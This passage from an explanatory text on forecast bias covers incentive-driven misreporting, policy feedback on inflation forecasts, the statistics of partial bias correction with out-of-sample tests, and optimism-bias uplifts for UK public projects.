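Counting the errors as well as averaging them shows that the median forecaster is too high half the time and too low half the time, despite an average error of −7.8 months. Someone who forecast the mean would be too high for 69% of projects. Comparing the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes also works here, since the median forecaster's average error is then zero. But the discrepancy still matters to anyone who adds forecasts together. An agency that budgets for 100 such projects by summing their median durations will set aside 39% too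 little, even though each forecast was a sound estimate of how long the project would *typically* take. The simplest safeguard is to tell forecasters in advance whether to report a mean or a median.

### Saying what pays

A forecaster may hold accurate beliefs but publish a forecast that differs from them. Keane and Runkle's argument that professionals have a financial incentive to be honest holds only if their pay or reputation depends on accuracy alone. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) cites research suggesting that professionals may have reasons to make more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered.

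A contest can give forecasters a reason to bias their forecasts. Suppose ten economists all expect growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a newspaper praises whoever comes closest. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a one in ten chance of winning when the tie is broken at random. If one economist forecasts 2.5% instead, she wins whenever growth exceeds 2.25%, which happens 40% of the time. Her chance of winning quadruples, while her expected squared error rises only from 1 to 1.25. An evaluator would find an average error of +0.5 points and might conclude that she is too optimistic, even though she believes exactly what the other nine believe.

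Other incentives work in the opposite direction. An economist who fears blame more than obscurity may stay close to everyone else's forecast, because few employers dismiss someone for a mistake that the whole profession made. A planning office might forecast that a project will take 12 months because the approval committee rejects anything longer.

An evaluator can't distinguish these motives from real beliefs using the forecasts alone, and so needs other evidence. The evaluator can compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones by the same people, or pay for accuracy under a rule that lets forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. The evaluator can also compare forecasts with what the forecasters do. If the planning office told the committee 12 months but hired its crews for 15, it probably expected 15.

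Mitchell and Pearce studied a panel of economists whose forecasts appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, where publicity could plausibly give them a reason to exaggerate. But that incentive doesn't prove that any of them did, and overconfident economists would also make extreme forecasts. Someone who still sees bias in the office's forecasts can argue that they misled the committee, whatever the office believed. The committee can reasonably add 3 months to those forecasts, but planners who find out may start forecasting 9 months. Training the planners in probability won't help, because they already know the right answer.

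### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a central bank's inflation forecast can affect what it predicts, because officials who see a high forecast may raise interest rates to bring inflation down. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern speculated that such reactions would make accurate public forecasts impossible. Two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction and still be right.

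Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show how this works and when it breaks down. In their model,

inflation = θ + action + luck

Here θ is the inflation that the forecaster would expect if nobody acted. In one version, the policymaker's action is x × (target − forecast), where x measures how strongly the policymaker reacts. Suppose the target is 2%, θ is 4%, and everyone knows that x is 0.5. A forecast of 4% would prompt an action of −1 point, so inflation would average 3% and the forecast would be 1 point too high. The right forecast is the one that remains correct after the reaction:

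F = 4 + 0.5 × (2 − F), so F = 3.33%

This forecast has no bias. Now suppose the forecaster knows only that x averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast further from the target causes a stronger reaction, and because the strength of that reaction is uncertain, inflation becomes harder to predict. The forecaster can reduce that uncertainty by moving the forecast toward the target.

| Forecast | Average inflation | Average error | Squared bias | Variance from the reaction | Total |
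|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33% | 3.33% | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3.20% | 3.40% | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Luck adds the same amount to both totals, so the biased forecast has the smallest mean squared error. Unlike a forecaster who penalizes overprediction and underprediction differently, this one minimizes ordinary squared error. The bias arises only when x is unknown and the policymaker responds to the forecast. If x were known, the forecaster could allow for it completely, and if the policymaker ignored the forecast, uncertainty about policy would add to the errors without biasing them.

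The bias remains when the policymaker understands how the forecaster behaves, but it can be small. In that version of the model, if x has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average error is only a tenth of the gap between θ and the target. The forecast is too low when θ is above the target and too high when θ is below it.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examined the Federal Reserve staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts in ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The average error stayed on one side of zero for long periods and then changed sign. A forecaster with a fixed preference for erring in one direction would not produce this pattern. The slope of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression also varied. It was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, below zero by the mid-2000s, and indistinguishable from zero in the last part of the sample.

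When policy responds to the forecasts, such a slope can mean that the policy is working, although it usually means that the forecasts are worthless. If the policymaker offsets the whole gap on average, inflation averages 2% after every forecast, high or low. The forecasts then don't predict inflation, even though the policymaker couldn't have stabilized it without them.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that feedback is the only explanation for these patterns, which a change of regime could also produce. It is also unclear what the Fed's staff were trying to predict. Many economists treat the staff forecasts as conditional on an assumed path of interest rates. If so, the forecasts were never meant to allow for the policymakers' response, and part of their error arose only because policy took a different path from the one assumed.

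The European Central Bank's inflation forecasts partly fit the feedback model, which predicts that forecasts will return to the target too quickly. The *Dispatch* reports that Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025) found no bias on average, but that the forecasts were 0.10 to 0.37 points too low when inflation was above 1.8%, a threshold close to the bank's target. They excluded the 2021 surge, so the result doesn't depend on it. But the bias was concentrated above the threshold, whereas the model implies that forecasts should be equally biased upward when inflation is below the target. A bank that wanted the public to trust its target might also publish forecasts like these, whatever its staff believed.

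Records of how policymakers acted on forecasts help to separate these explanations. If feedback causes the bias, the bias should be largest when the policymaker's response is hardest to predict and should disappear for forecasts that nobody acted on. A planning office could test this by withholding a random selection of its forecasts from project managers. If the forecasts it shares are too high because managers add workers to any project with a long forecast, the ones it withholds should be right on average. If managers always respond the same way and the office never learned to allow for that, it would still have made an ordinary mistake.

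## Testing the estimated bias on later forecasts and correcting for it

An evaluator who has estimated a forecaster's bias can subtract it from later forecasts. The corrected forecast is

F − b̂(X)

where b̂(X) is the estimated bias for cases with the characteristics X. The planning office's estimated bias is −3 months, so its next forecast of 12 months becomes 12 − (−3) = 15 months. The correction helps only if the estimate is accurate enough and the bias lasts until the next forecasts.

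### When a full correction pays

Write b for the true bias and b̂ for the estimate. The error of the corrected forecast for a new project is

(b − b̂) + u

where u is the rest of the error, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Suppose that the estimate is right on average and that luck on the new project is independent of luck on the old ones. Squaring and averaging then gives

mean squared error without correction = b² + σ²

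mean squared error with full correction = SE² + σ²

where SE is the standard error of the estimated bias. The correction removes b² but adds the variance of the estimate, so it lowers the expected squared error only if b² is greater than SE². In other words, the bias must be larger than its own standard error.

Because the office's 1,000 projects all shared one winter, the estimated bias still had a standard error of 0.90 months, or a variance of 0.81. The table compares true biases of 3 months and 0.5 months, taking σ² as 16.

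| True bias (months) | No correction | Full correction | Best partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25.00 | 16.81 | 16.74 |
| −0.5 | 16.25 | 16.81 | 16.19 |

Correcting the 3-month bias removes almost a third of the mean squared error, but correcting the half-month bias increases it, because the estimate of that bias is typically off by more than the bias itself. An evaluator who wrongly treated the projects as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.13 months and confidently correct the half-month bias anyway.

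The break-even rule is less strict than the usual test of statistical significance, which requires an estimate about two standard errors from zero, so a bias can be worth correcting before anyone can be confident that it exists. If the true bias is 1.35 months, or 1.5 standard errors, a full correction more than halves the squared error due to bias, from 1.82 to 0.81. Yet the estimate would pass the significance test only about a third of the time.

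### Correcting part of the bias

The evaluator can also subtract only a fraction k of the estimate. The expected squared error due to bias is then

(1 − k)²b² + k²SE²

The first term is the bias left uncorrected, and the second is the error that the estimate adds. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives −2(1 − k)b² + 2k × SE² = 0, so the best fraction is

k = b²/(b² + SE²)

For the 3-month bias, k is 9/9.81 = 0.92, and for the half-month bias it is 0.25/1.06 = 0.24. Correcting about a quarter of the half-month bias improves the forecasts slightly, but correcting all of it makes them worse. The formula resembles the one for shrinking a small group's average, with b² in place of the variance of biases between groups.

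k depends on the true bias, which the evaluator doesn't know. Using the estimate b̂ instead makes small biases look larger than they are, because b̂² averages b² + SE². With a true bias of half a month, b̂² averages 1.06, more than four times the correct 0.25. The evaluator can correct for this by using b̂² − SE² in place of b². An estimate of −3 months then gives a fraction of (9 − 0.81)/9 = 0.91. If the estimate is less than one standard error from zero, the fraction is negative, and the evaluator should leave the forecasts uncorrected.

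### Testing a correction on later cases

A correction always looks successful on the forecasts used to calculate it. Subtracting a group's average error from its forecasts lowers their mean squared error by the square of that average, even if the average was due to chance. A fair test needs later forecasts, and the correction must use only outcomes that were known when the forecaster made those forecasts. The test can take a long time, because using only projects that have already finished would leave out the slowest ones.

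One more year of projects isn't much of a test either, because those projects all share a single winter too. Suppose their average error before correction is −1 month, so the corrected forecasts are 2 months too long. This is only weak evidence that the correction was too large. The old and new averages each have a standard error of 0.90 months, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.81 + 0.81) = 1.27 months. The 2-month gap between them is only 1.6 standard errors, which two different winters could easily produce.

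Economic surveys that go back decades allow a better test. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether correcting for biases reported in earlier studies would have improved forecasts at the time. For professional forecasters, they used the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, which mainly covers interest rates. They focused on forecasts three quarters ahead.

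For each type of bias, they used the first 40 quarters to estimate how past errors depended on something the forecasters knew, such as their latest revision. They used the estimate to correct the next forecast, added another quarter of data, re-estimated the bias, and repeated this to the end of the sample. They then compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. To judge how much improvement could come from luck, they simulated 10,000 histories in which errors were unpredictable.

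The table shows the results for three corrections. "Average error" subtracts the average of past errors. "Latest revision" corrects for forecasters adjusting too little or too much when news arrives. Both apply to the average forecast in the survey. "Distance from average" applies to individual forecasts, on the assumption that someone who was above the average forecast in the previous survey will be too high again. A minus sign means that the correction reduced the mean squared error.

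| Forecast | Average error | Latest revision | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | +4.0% | +11.9% | −6.0% |
| Unemployment rate | +2.9% | +25.1% | −1.3% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | +7.3% | −1.5% | −3.4% |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +41.6% | +2.3% | −14.1% |
| Federal funds rate | −6.1% | −20.3% | −3.5% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −29.5% | +0.1% | −6.9% |
| Baa corporate bond yield | −40.2% | −5.2% | −13.0% |

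Most corrections to forecasts of the wider economy failed. Subtracting the average past error made forecasts worse for 11 of 12 economic variables, and correcting them based on the latest revision made them worse for nine. During the pandemic in 2020, for example, economists cut their growth forecasts, and the correction, which assumed that they always adjusted too little, cut them further. The economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

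Subtracting the average error improved forecasts of all eight interest rates and bond yields. The paper's text gives the largest improvement as 29%, but its detailed results show 40% for Baa bonds, the lowest-rated investment-grade bonds. All eight improvements reflect the same long fall in interest rates, which forecasters kept underestimating, so they are not independent successes. The correction would also make forecasts worse whenever rates unexpectedly rose.

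Correcting for distance from the average improved forecasts for all 23 variables, by between 1.3% and 20.6%. The gains built up steadily over time instead of coming from one episode. The correction uses the previous survey's average because forecasters can't see the current one before they answer. Purely random noise would not produce this result, since it would be unrelated from one survey to the next. Eva and Winkler suggest that some forecasters deliberately stand apart from the others, as in a contest where only the closest forecast wins.

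Households differed from one another much more. In the University of Michigan's survey, replacing each person's inflation forecast with a single number, estimated from past data, would have cut the mean squared error by 62%. The average household forecast was too high for about two decades from 1990, so subtracting the average past error worked well for a long time. After 2020, inflation rose much faster than households expected, and the same correction made their forecasts worse. Over the whole period, the correction reduced the error by only 2.8%. In a newer survey that began in 2013, where the inflation surge makes up a larger share of the data, it raised the error by 10%.

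### What a failed correction shows

The main objection to these tests is that they have low power, meaning they often miss a real bias. Early in the test, the evaluator has only ten years of data, so the estimated bias has a large standard error. Under the break-even rule, if the true bias is smaller than that standard error, correcting for it will usually fail even if the bias never changes. A test that fits one estimate to the whole history is better at detecting a stable bias because it uses all the data at once.

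Eva and Winkler accept this, but reply that researchers can rarely be confident that a bias is stable, and that knowing about a past bias is of little use unless it helps improve later forecasts. They think the failures are more likely due to changes in the biases. They also tried estimating each bias from only the latest 40 quarters, in case the biases drift, but this generally didn't help because the noise added by the shorter history outweighed the benefit of more recent data.

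The objection and the reply are about different questions. A failed correction is good evidence that a forecaster could not have used it to improve the forecast at the time, but weaker evidence that the forecaster was unbiased. A researcher who wants to know how people think may still care about a bias that was too small or too changeable to correct.

Some of the successes may also be luck. The paper tests 11 types of correction on 23 professional forecasts, or 253 combinations. If none of the corrections worked, about 13 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Many more than that passed, so luck can't explain them all, but it could explain isolated successes, such as that of one correction for housing starts. Farmer (2023), in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"*, agreed with testing on later forecasts but wanted the paper to allow for the number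 of tests. Farmer also suggested checking whether the excessive spread shrinks as individual forecasters gain experience. If it does, the pattern might persist only because newcomers keep replacing people who have learned.

### Correcting with many predictors

Eva and Winkler's corrections each use one or two facts about past forecasts. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, used far more information and had more success. They trained an algorithm to predict inflation and economic growth a year ahead from the survey forecast and hundreds of economic and financial series, which they condensed into about 70 predictors. They gave the algorithm only data available before the survey's deadline.

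Each quarter, the algorithm estimated many forecasting rules from older data using an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It tested the rules on more recent quarters whose outcomes were already known, then used the best-performing one to make a new forecast. The algorithm therefore departed from the survey forecast only when doing so would have helped in the recent past, which is a cautious form of partial correction.

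From 1995 to mid-2018, the algorithm's mean squared error for inflation was 15% lower than the median professional's and 38% lower than the median household's. For growth, it was 12% lower than the median professional's. From 2013 to 2018, the improvement over the median professional rose to 37% for inflation and 18% for growth. But the algorithm did not predict the recession that began in late 2007, and its errors then were about as large as the professionals'. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the error in that episode was unforeseeable.

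They also calculated, in hindsight, which mixture of the two forecasts would have been the most accurate. For inflation, it gave 68% of the weight to the algorithm and 32% to the median professional, and for growth, 83% and 17%. If the difference between the survey forecast and the algorithm's is the estimated bias, giving the algorithm a weight of 68% is the same as subtracting 68% of that bias from the survey forecast. The algorithm's full corrections were therefore somewhat too large, even though they were cautious.

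The algorithm usually gave the survey forecast less weight than the forecasters did, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to forecasters relying too heavily on their own judgment. In their model, if a forecaster gives private information a weight of 0.5 when it deserves 0.3, the best correction multiplies the forecast by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and makes up the rest from public data. Random noise in the forecasts would also lower the weight the algorithm gives them. Bianchi and colleagues think noise is an unlikely explanation because they got similar results for the average forecast, in which individual noise should largely cancel.

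This success is consistent with Eva and Winkler's results. Bianchi and colleagues also found that the latest revision did little to predict errors in later forecasts, even though it had seemed useful in earlier studies that tested it on the same data used to estimate it. Their algorithm did better by using other information. The test also ended in 2018, before the pandemic, which ruined several of the simpler corrections.

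The evidence that a forecaster could have done this at the time is incomplete. Forecasters in 1995 had the data but not the method, the elastic net, which statisticians introduced in 2005. The test also covers only about 23 separate years, because year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive quarters overlap. Bianchi and colleagues chose not to report significance tests, arguing that a forecaster should use whichever method has the lower expected error, however noisy the comparison. That is sensible advice for someone who must choose a method today, but it doesn't show how much of a 12% or 15% improvement would recur.

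### Biases that depend on inflation

If a bias changes with economic conditions, an evaluator can estimate a separate correction for each condition. The European Central Bank's bias may be an example, as the bank tends to forecast that inflation will return to its target sooner than it does. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024) studied forecasts from 1999 to 2023 in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, a working paper later published in a journal. They estimated the inflation rate at which the bias changed, and found it was 1.8% for nearly all horizons. They measured inflation using the previous quarter and the first month of the current one, which the bank would have known when it made its forecasts.

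We can apply the break-even rule to the four-quarter-ahead forecasts. When inflation was above 1.8%, they were too low by 0.37 percentage points on average. If the errors above and below the threshold are independent, the paper's figures imply a standard error of about 0.20 points for this average. That would justify correcting roughly 70% of the bias by adding about 0.26 points to each forecast. When inflation was below 1.8%, the forecasts were too high by 0.09 points on average, with a standard error of 0.17, so it would be better not to correct them.

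However, the correction is fragile. The average errors above and below the threshold differ by 0.46 points when it is set at 1.75% or 1.8%, but by only 0.17 points at 1.85%, where the difference is no longer statistically significant. The forecasts made when inflation was close to 1.8% evidently influence the result strongly, and a new set of them could easily change it.

Granziera and colleagues also excluded unusually large errors, such as those of more than 1.5 points at the four-quarter horizon. But forecasters can't know in advance which errors will be large, so they would have had to apply the correction in those quarters too. The paper doesn't test whether the correction improves later forecasts.

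Grouping forecasts by outcome can exaggerate a bias. When the researchers grouped the four-quarter forecasts by inflation at the end of the forecast period instead of the beginning, the average underprediction in the high-inflation group rose from 0.37 to 0.75 points, and much of that increase was due to luck.

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found a similar pattern in South Korea and did test corrections on later forecasts. They didn't have to estimate a threshold because the Bank of Korea announces its inflation target. The bank's forecasts for one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above.

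However, they group forecasts by inflation in the quarter in which the bank made them, and some of that quarter was still to come, so the grouping depends partly on the outcome. For example, a February forecast for the first half of the year is grouped by inflation from January to March. An unexpected price rise in March would raise the outcome and could also move the forecast into the above-target group. This would create some of the reported pattern even if the bank had no bias.

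The table gives the results of two of their four corrections. "Previous error" assumes that part of the last error will recur, and "separate averages" uses different average errors for inflation above and below the target. Each figure is the root mean squared error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the bank's own forecasts, so a figure below 1 means the correction improved accuracy.

| Quarters ahead | Previous error, 2016–2019 | Previous error, 2020 to mid-2024 | Separate averages, 2016–2019 | Separate averages, 2020 to mid-2024 |
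|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.29 |

The four corrections, each tested at four horizons, improved the forecasts in 8 of 16 cases before the pandemic but in only 2 afterwards. Seong and Lee recommend the correction based on the previous error, because the bank's errors tend to keep the same sign for some time. It adapts faster than a long average when the bias changes direction, but it failed at most horizons after 2020. Each period contains at most nine half-yearly outcomes, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Even so, the results give little support for applying any of these corrections automatically.

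### Uplifts for public projects

Governments routinely make such corrections when planning projects. British guidance calls the tendency to underestimate costs and delays "optimism bias", and planners correct for it by adding a percentage, called an uplift, to their estimates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* says that uplifts should use data from past or similar projects. It also provides percentages for broad types of project, which planners can use if they lack such data.

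NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership gives planners of health projects a similar table, which it traces to a study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The highest uplifts to construction costs are 24% for standard buildings, 51% for non-standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering and 66% for non-standard civil engineering. Planners start from the highest figure and reduce it as they deal with the usual causes of overruns. The uplift can decide whether a project goes ahead. A road with benefits of £130 million and an estimated cost of £100 million looks worthwhile, but not after a 44% uplift raises its cost to £144 million.

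For transport projects, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an "outside view", which means basing the uplift on the outcomes of similar projects instead of the details of the one at hand. In the usual method, reference class forecasting, the planner collects completed projects of the same type, compares each final cost with the estimate made at the same stage of planning, and applies the resulting distribution of overruns to the new project. The project type and planning stage serve as X, and the average overrun is the conditional bias with its sign reversed.

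Suppose ten completed roads had these overruns, as percentages of their estimates:

−5, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45, 70

The average overrun is 20%, so adding 20% to new estimates would make them right on average if the bias stayed the same. If the ten overruns are independent, the standard error is 7 percentage points, which is small enough to justify correcting nearly 90% of the estimated bias. A finance ministry that wants to avoid asking for more money might add 30%, which would have covered eight of the ten roads. The 30% includes a margin for bad luck as well as a correction for bias, so it would make estimates too high on average.

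The method depends heavily on which projects count as similar. A planner could compare a new tram line with all railways, with other tram lines, or with the few tram lines built in old city centers. Narrower classes fit the project better but contain fewer cases. A planner who wants approval also has a reason to prefer the class with the smallest overruns.

An overrun also isn't always a forecasting error. If a council adds two stations to a railway after the first estimate, the final cost is for a different project. In a note on its research into rail costs, the Department for Transport explains that bias was measured by comparing final costs with estimates that exclude contingency, so an optimism bias of 20% doesn't mean that the full budget was 20% too low. A planner who adds the uplift on top of an existing contingency fund could allow for the same risk twice.

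Selection also affects the size of the estimated bias, as it did for the client who hired the contractor with the shortest estimate. If governments prefer projects with low estimated costs, completed projects will have larger overruns on average than the full set of proposals would have had if built. An uplift based on completed projects therefore suits proposals that have already passed the same selection, but it is too large for a proposal that has not yet been compared with others.

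### When forecasters expect the correction

A correction can stop working because it draws attention to the bias. Suppose the planning office learns that a committee adds 3 months to all its forecasts, realizes that its projects take 15 months on average, and starts forecasting 15. The committee still adds 3 months and plans for 18. The average error, which was −3 months before any correction, is now +3, so the mean squared error is back to 25. The office's new forecasts, left uncorrected, would have had a mean squared error of 16.

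If planners who need the committee's approval instead lower their forecasts to offset the correction, the committee will see a larger bias and add more time, which gives the planners a reason to lower their forecasts further. In public projects, the correction can also raise the actual cost. If managers know the budget includes a 20% uplift, they may have less reason to resist requests for more spending, and the project could use up the whole uplift. The correction would then look accurate even if the project could have cost less.

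The Department for Transport updates its rail uplifts periodically to include more completed projects and to account for changes in the business environment and in how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways, makes its forecasts. Updating is difficult because the historical record mixes forecasts from before and after each change. If the committee combined 1,000 old projects with an average error of −3 months and 1,000 new ones with an average error of zero, it would estimate a bias of −1.5 months. Adding 1.5 months to the office's new forecasts, which need no correction, would raise their mean squared error from 16 to 18.25.

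The opposite mistake is to record only the corrected forecasts. If the office keeps forecasting 12 months and the committee's correction works, the corrected forecasts will have an average error near zero. A new evaluator could easily conclude that the office has no bias and drop the correction, which would bring back the 3-month error. The committee should therefore record the office's original forecasts, the corrected ones, and the date the office learned of the correction.

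The office can then estimate its current bias using only forecasts made after that date, but this leaves a smaller sample. One new year of projects gives a standard error of 0.90 months, and two years with independent winters reduce it only to 0.64. If the remaining bias is half a month, a full correction would still make the forecasts less accurate on average.
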